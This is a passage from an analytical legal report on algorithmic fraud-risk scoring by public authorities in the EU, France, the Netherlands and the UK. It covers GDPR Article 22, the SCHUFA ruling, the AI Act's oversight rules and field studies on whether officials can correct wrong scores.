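Administrative law usually lets people appeal against decisions, but it treats the choice of whom to check as a step in preparing a decision. The Dutch General Administrative Law Act, for example, generally excludes appeals against such steps unless they affect someone's interests separately from the later decision. This limit is sensible because, if people could go to court over every letter asking for receipts, a tax office would have much less time for checks.

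The rule assumes that people can raise any complaint when they receive a decision, but many never receive one. Inspectors looked through the bedrooms of the students DUO wrongly suspected, and the students then had no decision to appeal against.

People who do receive an unfavourable decision can appeal, but the appeal concerns whether they owe the money. A mother who forgot to declare a bonus owes the money back however Cnaf selected her file, so a judge may see no reason to ask about the selection. A court in Overijssel did examine how DUO had selected a student, and it excluded the evidence because the selection was discriminatory. However, it took national statistics to show how large the disparity was. A student has only her own file, which doesn't show whom DUO chose not to check.

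Many people do not know they have been sorted. Claire Hédon, head of France's rights ombudsperson's office, has asked how people can contest a decision if they know neither the criteria nor that the sorting exists, according to Entrevue's *Fraude sociale, algorithmes et droits*. Amnesty International likewise argues that a widespread lack of transparency leaves people powerless to challenge risk profiling.

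French law partly addresses this by requiring an authority to tell people when an algorithm contributed to an individual decision about them. People can then request the data used, the weights applied to their case and the part the algorithm played. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, a written parliamentary question, Paula Forteza asked the minister how Cnaf was applying the duty to inform. But an authority can argue that a check is not a decision, and that a later demand for repayment relies on what the inspector found rather than on the score. The law also has an exception for preventing offences. A family could therefore get a full explanation of how software calculated its housing benefit without getting any explanation of why an inspector came.

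A right to appeal a selection does not help much unless the authority also has to justify the selection. In Germany, a tax office must order a field audit in writing, and the taxpayer can object to the order. But the courts let tax offices audit businesses without any particular reason, as long as the choice is not arbitrary or meant to harass. A business that does not know how the office chose it will struggle to prove that the choice was arbitrary or meant to harass.

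### SyRI: suspects who were never told

A Dutch law gave SyRI (System Risk Indication) a legal basis in 2014. Municipalities, the tax authority and benefit agencies could use it jointly to look for fraud in a particular area. They supplied data from up to 17 categories, including work, property, debts and benefits. A central office linked the files, replaced names with codes and applied a risk model. The office then restored the names of the people the model had picked out, and analysts at a government inspectorate decided whom to report to the agencies. Each report went into a register for up to two years.

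The government did not have to tell people that it had used their data or that it had reported them as a risk. They could ask whether they were in the register, but people who had never heard of it were unlikely to ask. The government also refused to disclose the model and its indicators, because it thought people might adapt their behaviour.

Several civil society organisations sued, and on 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague found that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but objected that nobody outside the government could verify how SyRI worked. The claimants believed that it used self-learning methods, and the state denied this. Without access to the model, the court could not tell who was right or whether SyRI discriminated against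 people in the poor neighbourhoods where the government had used it.

The court also held that a risk report significantly affects someone's private life even though it has no direct legal consequences. This helps anyone who wants to challenge a selection, because it means that even a preparatory step can be serious enough to need safeguards. The government did not appeal, but the ruling came from a district court and concerned one law, so it does not bind other judges. An authority can also answer the main objection by publishing its model.

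### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model for childcare benefits in 2013. It learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications and scored new ones each month. Officials then checked those with the highest scores, in some cases before the parents received any money. For part of the time, the score also depended on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory.

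Amnesty's 2021 investigation of the scandal found that the officials who checked these applications were not told why the score was high. Without this information, they had to look for a problem without knowing what had raised the score, and they could not explain it to the parents. An official in that position may keep asking for documents until a parent cannot provide one.

If a parent received €10,000 but had no document to prove that she had paid €500 of her own share of the childcare costs, the authority could reclaim the whole €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. Parents who appealed therefore argued about receipts, not about the model that had selected them, and usually lost. When some of them asked for their files, the authority sent pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

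The model was only one cause of the scandal. A special fraud team treated all clients of certain childcare agencies as suspects without needing a score, and the harsh repayment rule turned small mistakes into huge debts. Explaining the scores better would not have changed that rule, but it might have revealed the use of nationality years earlier, because an honest notice to even one parent would have had to mention it.

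### The lawsuit against Cnaf

The organisations suing Cnaf avoided the problem of preparatory steps by challenging the whole system instead of one family's selection, so nobody had to prove that the model had selected them. Amnesty International (2024) has published an English version of their application. They first asked Cnaf's director to revoke the decision to introduce risk scoring. He did not reply, and French law treated his silence as a refusal from 16 September 2024. They then asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul that refusal.

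La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that fifteen organisations brought the case in October 2024 and that ten more, including trade unions and a group of single mothers, joined in January 2026.

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a decision. Cnaf says that the decision to check someone "remains human" because an inspector can consider other information and practical constraints. It also told the court that only a formal administrative act can be a decision under the GDPR. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replies that EU law has its own, broader definition, and that calculating the score is the decisive step because inspectors check nearly everyone in the top 1%.

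He also argues that if the score has little effect on who gets a check, Cnaf does not need to process millions of people's data to calculate it, so the processing is unlawful. This does not settle the matter, because a score can have a large effect on who gets a check even if the check has little effect on the person. A court therefore has to consider what the checks involve. Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations* says they can include home visits, questions to neighbours and the suspension of benefits, which affect a person far more than a letter asking for a payslip.

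On discrimination, Cnaf concedes in its January brief, quoted by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, that the model tends "by construction" to target low-income households more than wealthier ones, although it targets those with no income less. It adds that a random draw, or checks on the largest payments, would put different pressure on some groups. The claimants answer that they object to this construction itself.

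Every method of selection burdens somebody, as Cnaf says, but a random draw burdens everyone equally. Cnaf therefore has to show that its model finds enough additional errors to justify an unequal burden. The claimants say that Cnaf's own statistics show the model to be ineffective compared with other kinds of checks, and that under the GDPR Cnaf must prove otherwise. The obvious reply would be to compare the model's overall hit rate with that of a random draw, but Cnaf has not published such a comparison.

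In the passages Génération-NT quotes from an unpublished opinion, the rights ombudsperson writes that the tool "appears" to check the poorest people too often and that a "presumption of indirect discrimination seems established". This is more cautious than La Quadrature du Net's statement that the ombudsperson has confirmed serious discrimination. The opinion helps the claimants a good deal, because a presumption shifts the burden of proof to Cnaf, but Cnaf can still rebut it by showing that the model serves a legitimate aim in a proportionate way.

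Cnaf replaced its 2018 model while the case was under way. The claimants had challenged a refusal from 2024, when Cnaf still used the old model, and they had never seen that model's coefficients. They requested the coefficients on 28 January 2026 and had no answer when they filed their brief two days later. Under the access commission's 2022 reasoning, Cnaf should now release the coefficients, except perhaps those for criteria that the new model still uses.

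Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh therefore added a fallback request. If the court finds the refusal was lawful in 2024, he wants it to rule that the new model made the refusal unlawful from January 2026, and to end the scoring from then on. A 2021 ruling allows French judges to take such later changes into account. Without that option, an authority could escape judgment by replacing its model every few years.

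The written phase was due to close at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in the spring. No ruling seems to have been published by late July. The claimants also want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. A referral would make the answer apply across the EU but would probably delay it by more than a year.

### Remedies and their limits

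The simplest remedy is to give people a right to be told, on request, why they were selected. This takes little work if software can fill in a notice from the record, and it lets people correct wrong data. But only people who know they were selected will ask, and they are likely to be the ones with time and confidence. An authority that has already visited someone's home gains little from waiting to be asked, so it could give everyone the notice when the check ends. Even then, a single mother who learns that her benefits raised her score cannot tell from the notice whether the model treats single mothers fairly.

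Logging the selection route makes the reasons given for a selection more reliable. The log should record the route, any step an official took, the data as they stood on the day, the version of the model, the score and the cut-off. At Cnaf, the mix of the two models changes every month, so a score calculated today may not match the one that led to an earlier visit. The authority should keep the log at least until the time for appeals has run out. The log still depends on honest entries, and an official who picked a family because of its surname is unlikely to record that reason.

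Group claims suit a problem that is visible only in the statistics. The claimants in the SyRI and Cnaf cases could challenge a whole system without finding a victim willing to go to court. But such cases are slow. The SyRI ruling came six years after the law took effect, and the Cnaf case has already outlasted the model it was about. A win can also stop a system without giving anything to the people it wrongly selected. DUO's students got compensation from a ministerial plan, not from a judgment on the profile as a whole.

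An independent auditor can examine what the public may not see, including secret limits, training data and the files of people who were not selected. An audit is therefore the best answer to the secrecy argument. It works much like the procedure for trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where a neutral body sees everything and decides what the person may see. But most auditors can only recommend changes, and Bavaria's tax administration faced years of criticism of its risk management before it changed much. Few of the people affected will read an audit report and recognise themselves in it, so an audit would help them more if a finding of discrimination automatically reopened their cases.

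## What the law lets a machine decide alone

The duty to explain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* covers only decisions that a machine takes alone. Article 22 of the GDPR defines those decisions and, in principle, forbids them. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing ..." if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The ban applies only if a decision meets every part of this definition, so authorities and claimants argue about each part.

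### The parts of Article 22

Legal effects are usually easy to recognise. A debt notice changes what someone owes, and a refusal of housing benefit changes what they receive. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example of a "similarly significant" effect. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 add effects that last a long time, strongly influence people's circumstances or choices, or lead to exclusion or discrimination.

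A decision can have legal effects even if it is not unfavourable. When German software accepts a tax return, the assessment it issues has legal effects because it fixes what the taxpayer owes. The EU's separate data protection rules for the police and other criminal justice authorities are narrower and cover legal effects only if they are adverse.

"Solely" means that no official takes a meaningful part in the decision. Under the guidelines, involvement is meaningful only if the official has the authority and competence to change the result and considers the relevant data. Debt notices are still automated decisions if an official confirms a hundred of them an hour by pressing a button.

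"Automated processing" includes fixed rules and random draws as well as trained models, so an authority cannot avoid Article 22 by choosing simpler software.

However, the GDPR protects people, not companies. If an EU country copied Ukraine's system, Article 22 would protect a sole trader but not a limited company, even if the software blocked the same invoice. The company would have to rely on other law, such as the right to be heard. In *Sopropé* (2008), a case that did not concern software, the EU's Court of Justice held that customs must let an importer comment before it demands unpaid duty, and must consider what the importer says.

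### When an automated decision is lawful

Article 22 has three exceptions. A machine may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.

Public authorities nearly always need a law, rather than a contract or consent, to authorise fully automated decisions. A benefit agency has no contract with the families it pays, and a family that needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The GDPR's recitals mention monitoring fraud and tax evasion as purposes such a law may serve.

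Countries have used this exception differently. Germany's Fiscal Code authorises fully automatic tax assessments. The Dutch law that implements the GDPR lets public bodies take automated decisions needed for a legal duty or a public task, unless they are based on profiling. Under this law, a Dutch agency can let software calculate a child benefit from the number and age of the children, but not refuse the benefit because of a risk score.

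Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or religion. A machine may use such data for these decisions only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Until 2023, an organisation that calculated scores could argue that it did not decide anything. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret and said that its customers made the decisions.

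The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would have had no duty to tell her because it had not taken the decision.

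The judgment also settled an older dispute about whether the words "right not to be subject" create a right that people must invoke or a prohibition. The Court read them as a prohibition, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects.

A national law that authorises automated decisions must also require suitable statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. At a minimum, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

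The Court did not say how much a lender must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. A lender that refuses 98 of 100 applicants with a low score clearly does. If it refused 60 after its staff had looked at every application, it would be much less certain that it drew strongly on the score.

### Does selection for a check count?

According to minutes published by Cnaf, its ethics committee discussed this danger for Cnaf's own model in November 2025. Citing SCHUFA, a working group warned of a "real risk" that if the score was decisive, selection would count as an automated decision even when a person took part.

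The 37% of very high-scoring files that went a year without a check are weak evidence of human judgment, although the group saw them as a sign that inspectors did not simply follow the list. Cnaf left at least 12 or 18 months between two checks of the same household, so this fixed rule may have made some of those files unavailable. Others may have gone unchecked because the inspectors ran out of time.

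Better evidence would be the share of files that inspectors opened, considered and decided not to check. If they decided against checking one in four and recorded why, the score would be one factor among several, but if they did so for only one in a thousand, involving an official would change little.

Cnaf also has an argument that SCHUFA lacked. It calculates the score, chooses whom to check and decides on the benefits itself, so a family that asks for an explanation cannot be sent back and forth between two organisations. The Court's concern about a gap in legal protection therefore applies less directly. Its concern that organisations could get around the ban still applies, because any authority could place an official between the software and the outcome and call the result a human decision.

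Even if the score decides who gets a check, Article 22 applies only if the check significantly affects the person. A request for one payslip probably does not, a home visit probably does, and stopping payments until the inspector has finished clearly does. A container that waits a day at the port usually belongs to a company, and Article 22 does not apply to companies.

The EU's Court of Justice has not settled whether a risk report is an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI left the question open because it could decide the case on human rights grounds.

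Article 22 is best read as covering selection when the software in practice determines who gets an intrusive check. Oddly, this would include random draws, because a draw that sends an inspector to someone's home is as automated as a score that does so, and the visit is just as intrusive. A country that wants to use scores or draws without an official involved would need a law with safeguards.

Such a law would also have to deal with surprise visits, because people cannot ask an official to reconsider a visit they do not know about. The law could instead require an official to read each file beforehand and record a reason for going ahead.

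### Air passengers and self-learning systems

EU law is stricter about air passengers. Airlines must send booking data to a national unit that looks for terrorists and serious criminals. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria the unit set in advance. One criterion might be a one-way ticket on a known smuggling route, bought in cash the day before departure.

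A Belgian human rights league challenged the Belgian law on this system, and the Court of Justice ruled on the case (C-817/19) on 21 June 2022. It upheld the EU directive behind the law but interpreted it narrowly. The directive calls the criteria "pre-determined", and the Court held that this excludes self-learning systems that can change the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review.

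One reason is that the criteria must be determined in advance. If software gives last-minute bookings twice as much weight on Tuesday as on Monday, nobody determined Tuesday's criteria in advance. The Court also pointed out that nobody may be able to understand why such a program produced a match. The officer reviewing the match then cannot tell whether it is wrong, and the passenger cannot challenge it effectively in court. Dutch officials checking childcare benefits had the same problem as the officer when they received a high score without an explanation.

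The Court did not exclude every use of machine learning. Analysts could train a model on old cases, examine its criteria and weights, approve them and freeze them until the next review. Cnaf builds its benefits model this way. It is less clear whether the weights of a very complex model could count as pre-determined, because an analyst can freeze several million numbers without understanding their combined effect.

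The criteria must also be specific and proportionate, must not discriminate, even indirectly, and must take account of facts in a passenger's favour as well as suspicious ones. For example, if paying in cash counts against a passenger, the unit must also consider that she makes the same trip every month to see her parents.

An officer must then review every match individually before the unit passes it on to the police. The Court required this because at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison identified in 2018 and 2019 were false positives. Member states must give officers clear and objective criteria for the review, so that it does not depend on one officer's impression. Authorities may not take a decision that seriously harms a passenger solely because of the automated result.

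The judgment applies directly only to passenger data, so it does not prohibit self-learning software for cargo, and under the new customs code, customs authorities are expected to use AI. Screening passengers is also unusually intrusive because it covers nearly everybody who flies into the EU. But the reasoning about review is relevant wherever an official has to confirm a result. An official who cannot find out why the software flagged a case can only trust the software or repeat the whole investigation.

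### France and algorithms that rewrite their own rules

Four years earlier, France's Constitutional Council had reached a similar conclusion about administrative decisions in general. In 2018, parliament widened the range of decisions that authorities could leave entirely to an algorithm. A group of senators objected that self-learning algorithms might revise their own rules, so that an authority would not know the rules behind its decisions.

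In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The algorithm may not use sensitive data. The duty to tell people about an algorithm and explain it on request applies to these decisions too. If someone appeals to the authority, an official must decide the appeal.

The authority must also control the algorithm and its development well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it was applied to them. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

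This allows an authority to update a model. In the customs simulations by Kim and colleagues, the software retrained itself every week. A French authority that let such a model decide alone would need somebody to examine and approve each weekly version. Annual approval would be easier to do properly, but the model could fall behind changes in trade. A manager who approves 52 versions a year without looking at them would satisfy the wording but probably not the requirement of control.

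Under the French rules, an algorithm may not decide alone if the authority cannot explain it without revealing something the law protects, such as methods for detecting offences. A fraud office can therefore keep its criteria secret or let the software decide alone, but not both. This is a sensible rule, because when the person affected cannot see the criteria, an official who can see them at least takes part in the decision.

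The Council went further in a 2019 decision on a law that lets tax and customs services collect data from online platforms. No criminal, tax or customs proceedings may begin until the administration has assessed the person's individual situation, and it may not rely on the software's result alone. For this kind of data, an official must therefore be involved well before any demand for money. The Council did not specify whether a request for documents counts as the start of proceedings.

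### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

Unlike Article 22, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 regulates software by its purpose, whether or not an official makes the final decision. Most of its duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk.

The list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also includes systems that assess the risk posed by a person who wants to enter the EU, and systems that help examine asylum, visa and residence applications. Because these entries concern people, a customs service's system for scoring travellers could be high-risk, while its software for containers is not on the list.

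It is less clear whether a system that only selects benefit files for inspection belongs there, because it does not itself reduce or reclaim benefits. But the recitals include systems that determine whether recipients are "legitimately entitled" to their benefits, which nearly describes Cnaf's model. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare an assessment, but never those that profile people. Selection models for benefits should therefore usually count as high-risk.

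They must first count as AI. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so DUO's points table would probably have escaped it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of 2025 mention logistic regression among the established methods that can fall outside the definition, so Cnaf could argue that the Act does not cover its model. That would be a strange result, because a home visit affects a family in the same way whether a regression or a neural network selected them.

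### Tax and customs

The list has no separate entry for tax or customs administration. According to a recital, systems specifically intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

*Error 404*, an article about an earlier draft with a similar recital, counts at least 70 AI systems in the tax administrations of 18 EU countries. It calls the distinction between administrative and criminal purposes arbitrary. In tax law, it argues, a crime is usually an administrative offence committed on purpose. Software that selects returns for audit looks for missing income, and cannot distinguish a landlord who forgot to declare €30,000 in rent from one who hid it. By the time investigators know, the software has already had its effect. Countries also define tax crimes differently, so identical systems could fall into different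 classes.

This objection to the distinction is persuasive, but part of it is less serious than it looks. The recital refers to the system's intended purpose, which the developer can state before anyone uses it. A tool intended for both audits and criminal investigations is not "specifically" administrative, so its owner could not easily rely on the recital. Most audit selection still falls outside the high-risk rules. *Error 404* instead favors separating coercive systems, such as those that choose whom to audit, from harmless ones, such as chatbots.

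The omission does not exempt every system a tax office runs. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefits, so a model like the one it used would fall under the entry on benefits. If the office used the same technique to select income tax returns, the high-risk duties would not apply.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI to predict solely from profiling or personality traits whether a person will commit a crime. According to the recitals, the ban does not cover tools that look for fraud by companies in suspicious transactions, or that help customs find illegal goods, for instance by using known smuggling routes.

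### What Article 14 asks of human oversight

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its results and notice when something goes wrong. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a result and stop the system. The Act also calls for measures to keep them aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. A separate article requires the government body using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

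The oversight required depends on the risks, the context and how independently the system works. Article 14 does not require a person to confirm each result, except for some biometric systems. A benefits office could let software process 10,000 claims a day while a small team watches the error rates, investigates samples and can stop the process. The same arrangement would be illegal for air passengers, because an officer must review each match.

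Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne (2025) point out in *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* that a system's autonomy depends on how much human oversight people decide to give it, not on the software itself. They add that meaningful oversight is often hard to reconcile with machine learning whose workings nobody can follow. They argue that the GDPR, the AI Act and the European Convention on Human Rights do not adequately address the risks of AI in tax administration, and they propose guidelines for tax authorities that would, among other things, limit the state's coercive power.

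The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. It adopted the amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, as Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent les règles »* (2026) reports. The first date applies to benefits and borders, and the second to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

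The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless they significantly changed the design before then. An agency that starts using a benefits model in early 2027 will therefore have to comply with Article 22 immediately but not yet with Article 14.

### The United Kingdom reverses the starting point

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR, including Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Significant decisions by a machine alone are now generally lawful if the organisation provides safeguards. It must tell people about such decisions, let them respond, give them access to an official and let them contest the result.

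Suppose a British agency wants software to stop a benefit when an employer reports that a claimant's wages have risen. Under the old rule, the agency needed an exception, which in practice meant a law that authorised the automated decision. Under the new rule, it still needs a legal basis for using the data, but it no longer needs special permission to make the decision without an official.

The ban still applies mainly to sensitive data. For example, a machine may decide alone using health data only with explicit consent, or if a contract or a law makes the decision necessary and there is also a substantial public interest. Many decisions on disability benefits will therefore still need an official or specific legal authority.

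The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider how far profiling produced the decision, a question similar to the one in SCHUFA. British courts may take that judgment into account but do not have to follow it. Ministers can also change what counts as meaningful involvement through regulations, without a new act of parliament.

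The case for the British rule is that the old one made authorities have officials confirm results they had no time to examine, while the new one lets authorities reserve their staff for people who object. But the new rule shifts work to the person affected. A claimant whose payment stops has to notice the mistake, understand the notice and ask for an official, while the rent is still due. Under Robodebt, many people who did not owe anything never completed those steps. The rule is much better suited to decisions that an authority can reverse before they cause harm than to stopping someone's income.

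### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, in a part of the Digital Omnibus that is still under negotiation. The proposal would have turned the prohibition into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a company call an automated decision "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it.

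The member states have resisted the first change. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* that the change to the structure of Article 22 seemed to have disappeared from the Council's draft. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, a Presidency note from April 2026, confirms that the compromise keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions and moves the clarification about contracts to a recital. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, a later version of that recital also restates the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions.

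The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament had not adopted its own by late November, and talks cannot begin until it does, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A draft report by two parliamentary committees largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). But members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy (noyb, *Ranking*), so the text could still change.

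Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged. Even the Commission's version would have made little difference to tax offices and benefit agencies, because it mainly eased the rules for decisions under contracts. Authorities would still have needed a law with safeguards.

### What each legal system permits

The table compares the rules for the four steps. "Safeguards" include at least the right to respond, to contest the result and to have an official examine the case. The entries for Article 22 and the UK apply to people but not to companies.

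| Legal system | Scoring | Selecting for a check | Releasing or accepting | Adverse measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Permitted, unless a significant decision draws strongly on the score | Permitted for minor checks; intrusive checks that the software determines probably need a law with safeguards | Permitted under a law with safeguards if it has legal effects | Permitted only under a law with safeguards |
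| EU passenger-data rules | Permitted with criteria set in advance; no self-learning systems | An officer must review each match before passing it on | Permitted if there is no match | Not permitted on the automated result alone |
| French administrative law | Permitted | Unsettled in general; an official must assess the person before proceedings based on data from online platforms | Permitted without sensitive data if the authority can explain the algorithm and validates its changes | Same conditions as for releasing; an official must decide any appeal to the authority |
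| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Permitted; human oversight for high-risk benefit and border systems | Same as for scoring | Same as for scoring | Same as for scoring; no general duty to confirm each result |
| UK Act of 2025 | Permitted | Permitted; safeguards if the effect is significant | Permitted; safeguards if the effect is significant | Permitted with safeguards; stricter conditions for sensitive data |

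## Whether an official's override works

The EU's rules on air passengers, French administrative law and the AI Act all rely at some point on an official who can set aside the software's result. That protects people only if officials change the wrong results and leave the right ones alone. Research suggests that they can do this fairly well when they have information the software lacks, but do it poorly when they are looking at the same data.

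### What an official can add

An importer might declare that her tiles weigh 18,400 kg when the carrier's report says 22,100 kg. An official who phones her may learn that the carrier's figure includes the pallets. No model could have found that in the data, because nobody had recorded it. If a clerk mistyped the weight instead, an official with the original document can correct it, whereas the software will calculate the same wrong result every time.

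An authority can also require an official to write down why a check should go ahead. The importer can then dispute that reason, and a court can review it. The requirement may help officials notice when they have no reason for a check.

Someone must also be able to stop a system that goes wrong, because software repeats a mistake in every case that meets the same conditions. MiDAS kept recording fraud until Michigan's agency ended the practice.

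### What an override can cost

Two officials can treat the same case differently, as Ukraine's regional commissions often did. A review also adds delay, because a flagged container has to wait for a desk official before it waits for an inspector.

Officials can add prejudices that the software lacks, and at DUO their choices greatly widened the disparity in the scores. They can also sell their decisions, which is why Geourjon and colleagues want customs to rely less on human judgment. In Madagascar, insiders even manipulated the choice of inspector.

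The failure that is hardest to see from outside is an official approving flags without properly checking them. An official who has to confirm 400 flags in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. He will confirm nearly all of them, and the authority can then claim that a person made the decision. If a decision is wrong, he is recorded as having made it, although somebody else chose the model, the cut-off and the number of files he gets each day.

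### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best field evidence comes from child protection, where officials must quickly decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing its hotline workers a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports. The score estimated from public records how likely the children were to end up in foster care or to be the subject of another report. If the foster-care score was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

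A technical fault then turned some of the model's inputs into zeros, so workers saw wrong scores for some families. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly off. The fault provided a rare test, because showing workers false scores on purpose would have been unethical. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with those the model should have produced, using 11,802 reports in which the workers were free to decide.

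The workers caught many of the scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the correct score was higher, and in around 30% of the others. The findings support these choices, as investigators accepted more than half of the families with underestimated scores for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

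Workers did less well with scores that were too high, the error that matters most to an innocent family. They evidently noticed some of these errors, but they still investigated 57% of the reports labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Below the top range, they treated inflated scores much like correct ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the workers' success. The workers had heard the call and could still look up the original records, which did not contain the fault. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced. The researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well, since they might never learn to read the records without the score.

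In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from the one the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can also be misleading about a child, and the fault gives no evidence of how often workers notice when that happens.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar score in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. The teams could look up a score only for randomly selected households. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

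The researchers then matched the children with statewide hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of six hospital measures linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is a small change. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about one trial in 22. Several of the individual measures were statistically significant at the usual 5% level only when the researchers limited the sample to children reported in the first year. The evidence is good, but a second trial would make it much stronger.

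The teams investigated about 30% of reports, the same share as before, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often, so they did not get these results by following the score. The score summarised the family's past contact with the authorities but did not include the new report, which a team member had just read aloud. A child with no history could therefore have a low score despite a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Another child could have a high score because of a long history, although the new report described nothing that state law counts as abuse or neglect.

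Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' notes that teams with the score did not have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The score also seems to have corrected a bias in the teams' decisions. When the teams could not see it, they investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores, a difference that largely disappeared when the score was shown. This result is less certain because only about 4% of the children were Black.

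The trial compared people who had the score with people who did not. The law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the software decided alone, so the researchers estimated how such a group would have done and concluded that the teams with the score probably did better. This estimate is the study's only direct comparison of an override with full automation. The setting was also favourable to overrides, since several people discussed each family, whereas a tax official usually reads a return alone.

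### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, is much more pessimistic. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that they share two flaws.

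The first flaw is that people are bad at spotting the software's mistakes. London police who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges are free to ignore risk scores, but when they do, they often detain people the tool would have released. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces excessive trust in software but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people more confident in a wrong result. Green thinks the task itself is partly to blame, because an authority adopts software that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to find the software's mistakes.

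The second flaw is that requiring an official's involvement makes a bad system look safe. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, the service called the result a "second opinion". Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

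Oversight also shifts blame onto the officials who use a system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies that supplied the system more responsible than the officers who used it.

Green wants to replace this kind of oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before an authority uses an algorithm in important decisions, it would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable. It would also have to show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Once the system was running, the authority would keep monitoring overrides, for instance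 for racial disparities. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, regardless of the test results. But if a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, he would let the software decide mostly by itself, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

### How far his pessimism is justified

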